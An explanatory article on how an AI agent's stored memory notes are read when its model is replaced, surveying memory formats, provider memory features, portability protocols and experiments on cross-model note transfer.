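# How a new AI model reads the memories its predecessor wrote

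## What an agent's memory holds and what changes when its model is replaced

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions toward a task, usually with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account. Many agents also have a memory store, which is files or a database outside the model that keep information between sessions. The people who run an agent can replace its model and leave its memory in place. Replacements are frequent. Anthropic has deprecated most of its Claude models around a year after release, according to its help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. After a replacement, the new model (the successor) works from text that the old one (the predecessor) wrote. The two may differ in knowledge, writing style and reasoning ability, and the successor may interpret the text differently than the predecessor would have.

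### From an event to a note and back

Training gives a model its built-in knowledge, and ordinary use adds nothing to it. During a session, the model also has a context window, which is the limited amount of instructions, messages and tool results it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that in Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude agents for developers, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent had built up disappears when the session ends. Longer context windows reduce this problem, but *Agent memory*, a survey by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, notes that someone still has to decide which information should outlast the conversation.

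Suppose an agent does office work for a small software company. In January the head of finance writes to it: "We hope to have billing on the new system by March, provided the bank approves the test payments." Before the session ends, the model adds the line "billing migration likely done by March" to its notes file. The model that turns experience into stored memory is the writer. Here the writer kept the date and the uncertainty but left out the condition that the bank approve the test payments. In April an account manager asks the agent to invoice a client. The agent searches its memory files and opens the one on billing, a step called retrieval. The line is now in the context window with the request. The reader, the model that uses the memory, has to work out from the line which system to send the invoice from and whether to ask somebody first. If the company changed models in February,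 the writer and the reader are different models, and the reader can't recover the bank's condition from the line.

Upgrading the model doesn't change the lines already stored, but it can change the system around them, beginning with which model writes new notes. The successor now writes them, so the store gradually becomes a mixture of two models' work.

Replacing an agent's model can change its behavior even if its memory stays the same, because two models can respond differently to the same sentence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but that in Anthropic's tests a line of this kind stopped Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning first only at the lowest effort setting. This example comes from a developer's prompt, but a memory store could easily contain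 the same words.

Many stores also depend on an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The software turns the query into a vector *q*, compares it with the vector *n* of every stored item, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, *q·n* / (|*q*||*n*|), and passes the highest-scoring items to the reader. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so an operator who changes the embedding model has to recompute the whole index. The same query can then bring up different notes, even though the notes haven't changed. The embedding model is separate from the model that runs the agent, and an operator can replace either one alone. Claude's file-based memory doesn't use such an index. The model looks at file names and decides what to open, so replacing it also changes how the memory is searched.

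The instructions that surround the memory can also change when the model is replaced. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Over the same period, Claude Code moved from notes that users saved by hand with a hotkey to notes that Claude saves automatically. Such an upgrade changes who decides what enters the store as well as how the model uses it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills (reusable instruction files) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

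### Four ways to store what happened

Raw history is the complete record of every message, tool call and result. It would preserve the finance message word for word, including the bank, but it is long and disordered. If a user states a preference and later reverses it, both statements stay in the transcript, and AAIF observes that the application or the model has to determine which one should guide later behaviour. A successor with the raw history has everything its predecessor had, but has to interpret it all again.

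A system can instead leave the documents as they are and fetch passages from them when a question comes up. Retrieved passages keep the original wording, so the reader can see the evidence itself, but not the rest of the document. Similarity search is better at finding related text than exact strings, so AAIF recommends adding keyword search for filenames, version numbers and error codes. A search can also return an obsolete document alongside or in place of the one that replaced it, unless the store records dates, versions or status.

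Notes are free-form text in which a model has summarised what happened, leaving some of it out. They are short, people can read and edit them, and they aren't tied to any provider's format. But the evidence behind them tends to disappear, so a mistaken conclusion can remain after the material that would have exposed it is gone. The same file can also mix things the agent inferred with rules that a human approved. AAIF gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype, which an agent might record as a lasting preference. A reader who finds only "user prefers Python" cannot tell how the writer arrived at it.

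Fixed-schema records store each fact in a preset form, such as subject, relation and value. The billing note might become *billing migration, expected completion, March*. Software can sort, compare and update such records without interpreting prose, and some systems attach dates so that a later value supersedes an earlier one without erasing it. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, stores relationships between people, projects and other entities this way. But a record can hold only what its schema has fields for. The billing note would lose the word "likely" without a field for confidence, and the condition about the bank without a field for conditions. The dated history can also be incomplete. AAIF cites a user's report that Graphiti versions its relationships but can overwrite an entity's attributes, which would make some questions about past states unanswerable.

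Most working systems combine these formats. A coding agent may keep its current conversation in full, search the documentation for passages, and hold a small file of notes about the project.

### Memory in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic offers developers a memory tool for Claude in which the developer's own software stores the files. In an example from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. Claude requests a listing of the memory directory, and the developer's software returns the file names and sizes. Claude then asks for the file on customer-service guidelines, receives its text with numbered lines, and uses it to draft a reply. Claude can also create, edit, rename and delete files. Whenever a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction in capital letters to view the memory directory "before doing anything else" and a warning that the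 context window might reset at any moment.

Under that instruction, the model records status, progress and thoughts as it goes. Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5 is stricter: one lesson per file, a one-line summary at the top, the reason each lesson mattered, and no copies of what the chat history already records. A memory store written under both sets of guidance could contain a running diary alongside separate lessons, and a successor would have to interpret both together.

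In Managed Agents, the store appears to the agent as a directory of text files, which it reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other files. A session can have up to eight stores, each holding up to 10,000 memories, and the operator can make any of them read-only. Each store's description goes into the system prompt, along with any instructions the operator adds. Every change to a memory creates a new version. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and the recent versions of a live memory for longer. The service also records which session made each of the agent's writes, which is part of a note's provenance (the record of which model wrote it, when, and from what source). Anthropic describes no separate label for the model, so an operator who wants to know which model wrote a line would have to work back from the session.

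In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a consolidation step called dreaming in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). In this step, a model later rereads the memory and the records and rewrites the notes. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the operator supplies an existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. Claude merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. It writes the result to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged, so the operator can compare the two and discard the new one. The operator also chooses which model does the consolidation, from a list that in November 2026 ran from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2. One model can therefore write the original notes, a second consolidate them, and a third read the result.

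ChatGPT has moved in a similar direction. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, short items that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These items went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the June 2026 version, in which a background process draws on many past chats and revises the memory as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In terms of the four formats, ChatGPT now keeps both raw history (the old chats) and notes (saved memories and a synthesised summary). These are separate copies, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The summary that users can inspect may also leave out details that ChatGPT still uses.

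### What the providers say about a change of model

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its memory documentation what happens to stored memories when the model changes. OpenAI describes how users can correct, hide and delete what ChatGPT remembers, and its June announcement discusses at length memories that become outdated as time passes, but neither source mentions replacing the model. Anthropic states only that Managed Agents memory is available with all models.

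Anthropic's upgrade instructions imply that an agent's memory store carries over when its model is replaced. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that Managed Agents users need to change only the model name. The later guide for Claude Fable 5.2 adds a few settings to check and tells developers to review the system prompts, skills and "other instructions" that they carry over. It doesn't mention memory stores, although it gives precise rules for another kind of inherited text, the blocks of reasoning inside an unfinished conversation. On Anthropic's own interface, Claude Fable 5.2 can read Claude Fable 5.1's blocks but not the reverse, and the system drops any blocks that the model can't read. Memory files need no such rule because they are plain text, but the guide gives developers no way to test whether the new model understands them as its predecessor did.

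The help page for people who miss a retired model is the exception. Anthropic recommends turning on memory and letting Claude search past chats, which can help new models "immediately adapt to your preferences and communication style", but acknowledges that these measures can only partly recreate the experience of a particular model. For developers, Anthropic suggests that Claude Fable 5 can build up a memory by reviewing past sessions, but it presents this as a way to start a memory store and doesn't advise developers on what to do with one that an earlier model has already filled.

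### Four notes that a successor might misread

Suppose the invented office agent has four notes in its store when the company replaces its model.

- "Stable version of the library is 4.2", a public fact about software the company uses: a successor with a later knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing) may know of version 5.0 and still follow the outdated note, or may override it when the company has good reason to stay on 4.2.
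- "Billing migration likely done by March", a plan: a successor that reads this in April may take it as a report that the migration has happened, and send invoices from a system that is not yet live.
- "No client emails without sign-off", a commitment, meaning a stored promise, rule, permission or plan that is meant to bind later action: a successor may count its own review as the sign-off, because the note leaves out whose approval it requires.
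- "User likes short answers", a preference: a successor that already writes more briefly than its predecessor may shorten its answers further and drop a warning that the user needed.

These mistakes need different remedies. The library's website lists the current version, but not the version the company wants. Only people at the company know the status of the migration or who gives sign-off. The best evidence about the user's preference is probably in the old conversations, which may show that the user was complaining about one rambling reply.

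There are three main views on how to handle an agent's written memory when its model is replaced. The first is that the memory can be carried over to any model, since any capable model can read plain text. The second is that notes reflect the habits of the model that wrote them and are less useful to other models. The third is that each new model should make its own notes from the original record, which is possible only if someone has kept that record. Choosing between these views depends on five disputed questions: how much is lost in a handover, and at which step; whether the new model relies on the note or its own knowledge when they conflict; what happens when notes and models have different knowledge cutoffs; whether earlier plans and commitments keep their meaning; and whether learned preferences, and with them the agent's character, survive the change.

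## The view that written memory can be carried over to any model

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, gives the fullest statement of this view in a December 2025 research post. Letta treats an agent as the combination of its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the text in its context window, including any stored notes. An agent can learn through either. An operator who moves to a better model loses everything the agent learned through further training, but can pass its revised notes to the new model. "The weights are temporary; the learned context is what persists," Letta writes. People can also read a note and delete it if it is wrong, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

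By June 2026, Letta had added an economic argument. Models go out of date quickly, and no single model is best at everything. At the time, Letta rated GPT-5.5 highest for backend engineering and GLM 5.2 highest for frontend design. An agent may therefore run on several models at once, and those models need a memory they can all use. Letta expects this memory to become worth more than any of the models because it is specific to its owner and grows with use.

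Others base the view on ownership. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), in *Memory Belongs to the User*, argue that email and calendars eventually got open formats and that AI memory should too. Jumper (2026), in *The Model Is Rented. The Memory Should Be Yours*, makes the case for companies. A company might be able to download every document it ever submitted to a provider and still not get its memory back, because only the provider knows which document is authoritative or which decision replaced an earlier one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also calls for a "user-governed layer of context" that moves between tools.

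These writers disagree about who owns the memory. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues say the user does, Jumper says the company does, and Ravindran (2026), in *Portable Agent Memory*, says the human operator does. In the office example, the note "User likes short answers" describes an employee but sits in the company's store, so it would not have the same owner under all three principles. Ownership is a reason to let people take their notes elsewhere, but it doesn't show that another model will use the notes well.

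Many of the view's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Letta markets its developer kit as a way to keep an agent's identity and memory across models. Mem0 sells its memory service as a "memory passport" and has raised $24 million on that idea, according to Portable AI Memory's *The AI Memory Portability Problem*, a page from the makers of a competing format. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues work at MacPaw, a software company that uses their format in its memory system.

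### Import and export between providers

The large AI providers promise portability mainly to people who are thinking of switching. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells them that after a transfer that takes less than a minute, "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user prompts the old assistant to list everything it remembers, pastes the reply into Claude's settings, and can then review what Claude has stored. To leave Claude, the user asks it to write out its memories verbatim and saves the answer.

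During an import, the old assistant lists its memories, then Claude extracts what it considers key information and saves it as separate entries. Either model can drop or reword something. Anthropic tries to limit changes by the old assistant with a prompt that requests dates and the user's own words, forbids summaries, and asks for confirmation that the list is complete. The risk from Claude's extraction remains, since Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic calls the feature experimental.

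Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same copy-and-paste method, but Gemini also accepts a user's full chat history in files of up to 5 GB, which gives the new model the original chats as well as the old model's notes. Google doesn't offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, although European data-protection law gives people a right to move their personal data.

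A service that replaces its own model can skip these steps because the files stay where they are, but the new model still has to interpret them.

### What a portability format adds

Ravindran, who works at Microsoft, designed Portable Agent Memory as an open protocol for moving memory between agents that run on different models. It divides memory into five components, each with its own schema. The office agent's memory might be divided like this:

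- Episodic memory records events in order of time, such as the January message from the head of finance.
- Semantic memory holds facts as fixed-schema records, with a confidence score: *billing migration, expected completion, March*, 0.7.
- Procedural memory holds skills and workflows, such as the steps for issuing an invoice.
- Working memory holds current goals and pending actions, such as the invoice that the account manager has just requested.
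- Identity memory holds preferences, communication style and operating policies, including the rule about sign-off for client emails.

Provenance links connect each entry to the entries it came from. The software computes each entry's ID from its contents and lists the IDs of its source entries. If somebody alters an entry, its contents no longer match its ID, and the entries derived from it also fail the check. In the office example, the fact about March would link back to the finance message, where anyone could find the condition about the bank.

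These links can reveal tampering but not a bad summary, because a false statement also gets a valid ID. Ravindran's sample file lists as a fact that a company reported revenue of $4.2 billion. The linked event records only a user's request for a financial summary, so following the link would not confirm the figure.

Before a new model sees any of this, the software runs a seven-step process that Ravindran calls re-hydration. It verifies the file, removes entries that the agent has no permission to read, and scores the rest for relevance:

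relevance = 0.2 × recency + 0.3 × salience + 0.4 × similarity + 0.1 × depth

Salience is a stored rating of the entry's importance, similarity compares the entry with the current task, and depth favors entries close to the original events. The software includes entries that score 0.7 or more word for word, summarizes those between 0.3 and 0.7, and drops the rest. It then formats the text as key-value pairs or prose, depending on the target model, adds a warning that the contents are not instructions, and places everything after the system prompt.

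The memory is therefore adapted to the new model only in length and layout. No step checks whether the new model understands "likely done by March" as the old one did. The warning protects against malicious instructions planted in memory, but it also requires the model to treat everything in the memory as "factual context only", including the rule about client emails.

Ravindran tested the protocol across models in a small pilot, moving memory from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4 Turbo, from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models were about two years old when the paper appeared. Of the 50 tasks, 15 were in coding, 20 in question answering and 15 in planning. Ravindran divided the new model's success rate after the transfer by the old model's success rate before it, so a score of 1.0 means that the new model did as well as the old one. The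 three pairs averaged 0.88, 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.35 for a new model with no memory.

Ravindran calls these results directional rather than definitive. They show that transferred memory was much better than none, but not how much the protocol contributed, because no model received the same information in the form of ordinary notes. The ratio also depends on the new model's ability, so a model that is better at coding can score well even if the transfer loses information. Planning had the lowest scores after transfer, which Ravindran attributes to working memory being "inherently model-specific". But planning also had the lowest score without memory, 0.28, and it improved about as much as coding and more than question answering.

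The MacPaw format addresses a different problem, keeping a store intact as it moves between programs. It treats the original text as what needs to move, and each receiving system computes its own embeddings. It preserves fields that the receiving program doesn't recognize. It also carries a record of every deletion, which the importer applies first so that an old backup can't restore text the user has erased. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues show that two programs, one in Python and one in Swift, produce byte-for-byte identical files. Their tests don't cover what a model does after reading those files.

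### Other models reading GPT-6 Astra's notes

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave one model's notes to other models unchanged. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, steer a simulated two-armed robot, using camera images to choose where each hand should move next. GPT-6 Astra wrote two texts for each task. The task memory, based on a single demonstration, lists the stages of the task and describes how the finished result looks. The working memory is a persistent notes file of up to 32 KB. GPT-6 Astra revised it after each of up to 15 training episodes, adding coordinates from earlier attempts and lessons about procedure, recognizing when a task is complete and recovering from errors. The researchers then froze both texts.

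Each model attempted 130 test episodes, five for each of 26 tasks, once with the task memory alone and once with the working memory as well.

| Model reading the notes | Success with task memory only | Success with working memory added | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.8% | 53.8% | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.8% | 13.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (the writer) | 60.8% | 81.5% | 20.7 |

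Gemini 3.8 Flash gained more points than the model that wrote the notes, but it also had more failures to correct. The same notes eliminated a smaller share of failures in weaker models, cutting GPT-6 Astra's by about half, Gemini's by two fifths and DeepSeek's by an eighth.

A second test suggests that exact details carried over especially well when they still applied. Four models each attempted two tasks 20 times with GPT-6 Astra's notes and 20 times without. On packing glasses into a box, where the layout stays the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0% to 90%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 0% to 70%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 0% to 40% and GLM-5.3-Flash from 0% to 20%. In a typical episode, about 60% of Gemini's and MiMo's moves ended within a centimeter of a position in the notes. On placing utensils in a holder, where the layout varies, Gemini rose from 20% to 35% and none of the others got above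 10%. Copied positions can't explain all of the benefit, because in the 130-episode test Gemini doubled its successes on tasks with varying layouts, from 26 to 52 out of 95.

The notes did not pass on a habit that GPT-6 Astra had never written down. When GPT-6 Astra lifts an object, it almost always tells the gripper to close completely, which makes the fingers squeeze. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often set the gripper to the object's measured width, so the fingers touched the object without holding it firmly. It did this in 19% of its lifting moves, with or without the notes, compared with 5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yao and colleagues explain that GPT-6 Astra closes the gripper so consistently that its notes never mention doing so. GPT-6 Astra wrote its lessons by reviewing its own attempts, especially the failures, so it had no reason to record a habit that rarely caused one, even though a model without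 that habit would need the note.

The experiment is good evidence that one model's text can help another, but it differs from a typical upgrade because the other models were all weaker than the one that wrote the notes. An operator usually replaces a model with a stronger one. Only GPT-6 Astra read its own notes, so the results can't show whether Gemini would have done better with notes it had written itself.

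### A graph memory with two different writers

In *From Experience to Strategy*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead varied which model wrote the memory. A Qwen3 model attempted 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents. GPT-4o, a larger model, converted each attempt into a standard sequence of steps, such as planning, searching and analyzing the results. It then compared the sequences that led to right and wrong answers, and wrote general strategies. The resulting graph links questions to sequences and sequences to strategies.

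The system used another 5,000 questions to adjust the strength of these links. For each strategy *k*, it compared the agent's reward with and without the advice, Δ*R*ₖ = *R*(with *k*) − *R*(without), and strengthened the links to strategies that helped. When a new question comes in, the system finds similar old ones and puts the most strongly linked strategies in the prompt.

The readers were two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Across seven question-answering datasets, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.334 to 0.365 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.279 to 0.351 for Qwen3-4B, although nearly half of Qwen3-4B's gain came from one dataset, PopQA. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the writer, the averages were 0.369 and 0.357. Scores on individual datasets changed more, and in both directions. For Qwen3-8B, the Bamboogle score rose from 0.392 to 0.434, while the 2WikiMultiHopQA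 score fell from 0.354 to 0.336.

Xia and colleagues conclude that their memory is "largely model-agnostic", but their conditions favored that result. The experience came from a Qwen3 model, the same family as the readers. The prompts required general advice in a fixed format with cautious wording, which left the writer little room for its own style. The training step weakened the links to advice that didn't help. An ordinary notes file has none of these safeguards. The writer's contribution was also modest. Showing the readers past attempts brought their scores to 0.352 and 0.325, and GPT-4o's strategies added only 0.013 and 0.026.

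### Whether a readable note is read in the same way

People who call memory portable may mean only that a new model does better with its predecessor's notes than with none. Ravindran's pilot and the robot experiment both support this, at least on average, though inherited notes could still do harm on some tasks. People may also mean that the new model does about as well with those notes as with its own, which none of these experiments tests. Xia and colleagues come closest, but neither of the models that wrote notes in their study was also tested on reading them.

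The argument from plain text shows only that a successor can read the words "User likes short answers", which is less than either claim. The effect on the successor's answers depends on how long they already are and how firmly it follows stored preferences, and models differ in both. In Letta's own evaluations, GLM-5.2 did well on coding benchmarks but was among the weakest models at writing memories and following them. In June 2026, Letta acknowledged that the memories general-purpose models currently write do not consistently change agents' behavior, either across models or across sessions with the same model.

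Letta replies that models can get better at both reading and writing memories. Each generation of models gets more out of the text in its context, so a good note should become more useful after an upgrade. To improve the writing, Letta proposes specialized memory models. A developer would train such a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its notes help an agent on later tasks, including tasks the agent performs with a different model. This would encourage notes that include what another model needs, perhaps even that the gripper should close completely.

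This is the best answer available to the view's supporters, and the robot results fit its first half, since the stronger readers got more use out of the same notes. But a better reader can't recover a condition that the writer left out. It can at most notice that something may be missing and ask. The proposal for memory models also concerns future notes, and the June post reports no results from such a model. An operator who upgrades today inherits a store written by a general-purpose model that wasn't trained to write for its successors. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) shares the goal of making memory outlast its model, but recommends testing the new model on the old store before relying on it.

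Letta's longer-term forecast that agents will develop forms of memory "beyond human comprehension" creates a further difficulty for the view. These would involve new languages, extreme compression and latent representations, which are a model's internal numbers rather than words. People could no longer inspect or correct such a memory by reading it. A successor might not be able to read it either, because different models represent information differently internally.

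## The view that notes carry the habits of the model that wrote them

Notes in plain English can still suit one model better than another, because a model's notes about a task also describe how that model handles it. Suppose the office agent's old model often lost its place in long spreadsheets and left the note "Read the invoice sheet 50 rows at a time." A successor that can take in the whole sheet would work more slowly if it followed the note, and might not notice that two invoices 200 rows apart are copies. It can't tell from the note whether the limit comes from the spreadsheet software or from its predecessor's weakness.

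Supporters of this view claim that a model gains less from another model's notes than from its own. They also make a stronger claim, that another model's notes can make it perform worse than it would with no notes, which researchers call negative transfer. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for both claims. They describe a model's attempt at a task as τ = *f*(*s*, *b*), where *s* is the reasoning that the task requires and *b* is the model's own bias, such as a favorite method or shortcut. Notes drawn from one model's attempts preserve some of *b* along with *s*. The formula is an assumption, but an experiment with transferred notes gives it some support.

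### Notes from a larger model

Chang and colleagues used three models from 2024. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B belong to one family, and Llama-3-8B belongs to another. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The notes on each past attempt contained the type of problem, the general steps of the solution and a reusable template. The agents then took MATH500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic), and MBPP and HumanEval (short Python programs) with the most relevant notes in their prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

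| Reader and notes | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no notes | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, its own notes | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the 32B model's notes | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MemCollab | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, no notes | 27.4 | 73.0 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, its own notes | 29.2 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 42.7 |
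| Llama-3-8B, the 32B model's notes | 18.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MemCollab | 42.4 | 74.4 | 49.8 | 48.8 |

The 32B model's notes raised its own scores on all four tests. They lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MATH500 and HumanEval and raised them slightly on the other two tests. On GSM8K, they helped Qwen2.5-7B a little more than its own notes did. The loss on MATH500 was 8 questions out of 500. The loss on HumanEval was larger, about 14 programs out of 164, but scores on that test vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs without notes. These results support the moderate claim more firmly than the strong one, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.8 points on MATH500 from its own notes and nothing from the larger model's.

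The evidence of harm is clearer for Llama-3-8B. With the Qwen notes, its number of correct answers on MATH500 fell by almost a third and its GSM8K score fell by 16 points, though its HumanEval score rose. But its GSM8K score also fell by nearly 10 points with its own notes, so a difference between models can't explain all of the damage.

### How MemCollab builds shared notes

MemCollab is Chang and colleagues' method for writing notes that several models can use. It compares different models' attempts at the same task:

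1. Several models attempt a training task, and software checks their answers.
2. The system chooses a preferred attempt. This is the strongest model's attempt, unless that model failed and another succeeded, in which case the system picks one of the correct attempts at random. If every model failed, the strongest model's attempt still serves as the preferred one.
3. The strongest model compares the preferred attempt with each of the others. It looks at the choice of method, the plan and the interpretation of tool results, and identifies a principle *i* that the preferred attempt followed and an error *v* that the other one made.
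4. The system stores the difference as an instruction, *m* = (enforce *i*; avoid *v*), with labels for the task category and the two models.
5. When a new task arrives, the system keeps only entries from the same category, and then only those from comparisons in which the current model took part. It ranks these by similarity to the task and puts the best matches in the prompt.

In one probability problem, for example, a model treated events as independent when they weren't. The preferred attempt instead calculated each probability given the earlier events. The resulting note was an instruction to list the dependent cases, and an agent that had been making the same mistake used it to solve a similar problem.

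The comparison should remove habits that make no difference to success. However, the method could also store a habit that merely accompanied the stronger model's success as something to enforce, because that habit is a difference between the two attempts too. The gains don't depend entirely on identifying the better attempt. When Chang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected attempts, Qwen2.5-7B's MBPP score fell from 57.6% to 52.9%, which was still above its scores with no notes and with its own ordinary notes.

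MemCollab also raised the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 63.8% to 73.8% on MATH500. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, GPT-5-mini's average task completion rose from 47.7% to 63.3%.

### Style, difficulty or poor note-taking

The harm from transferred notes has at least three possible causes. The notes might reflect a way of working that doesn't suit the model reading them, recommend methods that model can't carry out, or simply be bad.

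The wording of the notes is probably not what causes harm. In MemCollab, the strongest model writes every entry, so Qwen2.5-7B got its best results from entries written by the 32B model. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the entries itself from the same pairs of attempts, it scored 65.9% on HumanEval, compared with 74.4% when the 32B model wrote them. If the 32B model's habits did harm, the harm came from how it solves problems rather than how it writes.

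Task difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Qwen2.5-7B can already solve most GSM8K problems, and the larger model's notes did no harm there. On harder tests, a small model may start on a method it can't finish. Chang and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish this from a mere difference in methods, because they transferred ordinary notes only from a larger model to a smaller one. They also paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B, which is about the same size, but only to test MemCollab, and they didn't give either model the other's ordinary notes.

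Poor note-taking explains much of the result in programming. Chang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B make notes by comparing two of its own attempts. This raised its HumanEval score from 42.7% to 73.3%, almost as high as with MemCollab, without help from another model. A model that writes notes from a single attempt can't tell which steps mattered. In mathematics, the second model did help. Comparing its own attempts brought Qwen2.5-7B only to 58.4% on MATH500, against 67.0% with MemCollab. But the second model also supplied correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B might never have found, so this gain isn't necessarily due to the removal of habits.

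Notes can do harm even when the same model writes and reads them. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini notes it had written on other kinds of programming tasks, then examined tasks it had solved without the notes but failed with them. Some notes looked relevant but came from a task with a different structure. Others described a checking routine, which gave the model false confidence in a wrong answer. In other cases, the model applied a good practice where it didn't belong, such as when it tried to write files in C++ using a method from R. These failures could also happen after a change of model.

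### Translating notes for each reader

In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) accept that models will write and read differently, and put a translator between the model that writes and the model that reads. They began with a pilot study that varied the writer and the reader separately.

In one study, up to seven models received the same question with all of the supporting facts except the last, and each wrote a short note on what was missing. GPT-5.4-mini then answered the question from each note. Its answers disagreed on 38.8% of the HotpotQA questions with two writers and 65.0% with seven. The increase is partly arithmetic, because any mismatch among the answers counts as disagreement and more notes create more chances for one. The study also had no control in which one model wrote two notes, so some of the disagreement may be random variation rather than a difference between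 models.

Researchers had GPT-5.4-mini reword a reference note in several ways meant to keep its facts, then gave the versions to six models. The models' answers changed with the wording on an average of 30.0% of questions in HotpotQA, 20.8% in 2WikiMultihopQA, and 71.3% in MuSiQue, whose questions require four linked facts. However, the automatic check on the rewordings could accept one that kept only a quarter of the key terms, so some versions may have lost facts as well as changed style.

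The translator consists of two small language models. One, the write operator, turns the evidence and the current model's output into a note. The other, the read operator, rewrites the stored notes for the model that will use them next. Each operator receives a profile of the model concerned, with its name, a short description, and details such as its family, size and preferred reading style. The software converts the profile into a vector and then into eight artificial tokens, which it places before the text.

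In one example, the question was which of two films, *Hell to Pay* and *Darwin's Nightmare*, has the younger director. GPT-5.4-mini's note contained one director's birth year, 1965, and an instruction to look up the other's. The write operator produced a neutral note with both years, 1965 and 1966. The read operator then turned that note into a compact list for GPT-5.4-nano, a table for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and instructions to compare the dates step by step for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

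Besides translating the note, the write operator added a birth year from the retrieved evidence, so part of the system's benefit comes from more complete notes. The operator also removed most of the writer's uncertainty, which Yang and colleagues count as an improvement. That works for a birth year that the evidence settles, but the successor needs the word "likely" in the office agent's note "billing migration likely done by March".

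### Training the translator on the worst-served models

A translator trained for the best average score could neglect some models. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate how much each model *L* gains from the operators:

Δ*R*(*L*) = *R*(*L* with the operators) − *R*(*L* with a naive store)

*R* is the average reward for answering questions. The naive store keeps everything and shows all of it to the reader. The formula compares each model with itself, so a strong model doesn't appear well served just because it answers most questions correctly anyway.

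During training, the system chooses a model for each step with probability proportional to *d* × exp(−*η*Δ*R*(*L*)). The factor *d* favors models unlike those already chosen for the same question, and *η* sets how strongly the system favors models with small gains. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *η* is 1.2, a model with a gain of 0.1 is about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with a gain of 0.4, for equal *d*. The system keeps the best 30% of the resulting runs, and the operators learn to imitate the notes in them. The best value of *η* was between 0.8 and 1.6, depending on the dataset and the measure.

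The next table shows the results as F1 scores, which measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accumulation of notes | 53.1 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Best competing method | 55.2 | 51.4 | 21.5 |
| Rosetta Memory | 65.8 | 61.0 | 34.2 |
| Rosetta Memory without the write operator | 45.5 | 47.9 | 25.1 |
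| Rosetta Memory without the read operator | 60.4 | 49.0 | 27.2 |
| Rosetta Memory with one profile for all models | 46.0 | 47.0 | 22.6 |

The profiles are the part of the system most relevant to the view that models need different notes. When every model had the same profile, scores fell by 12 to 20 points, and on HotpotQA the rewritten notes were worse than unchanged notes. The tests were small, with 159, 67 and 62 questions.

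The row without the write operator is the most relevant to someone who inherits a store, because the old notes already exist and only the reading side can change. In that row, the read operator worked from raw material. It did better than plain accumulation on two datasets but 7.6 points worse on HotpotQA. Someone with old notes could also run them through the write operator, but if the original evidence is gone, the write operator could not add a missing fact as it did in the film example.

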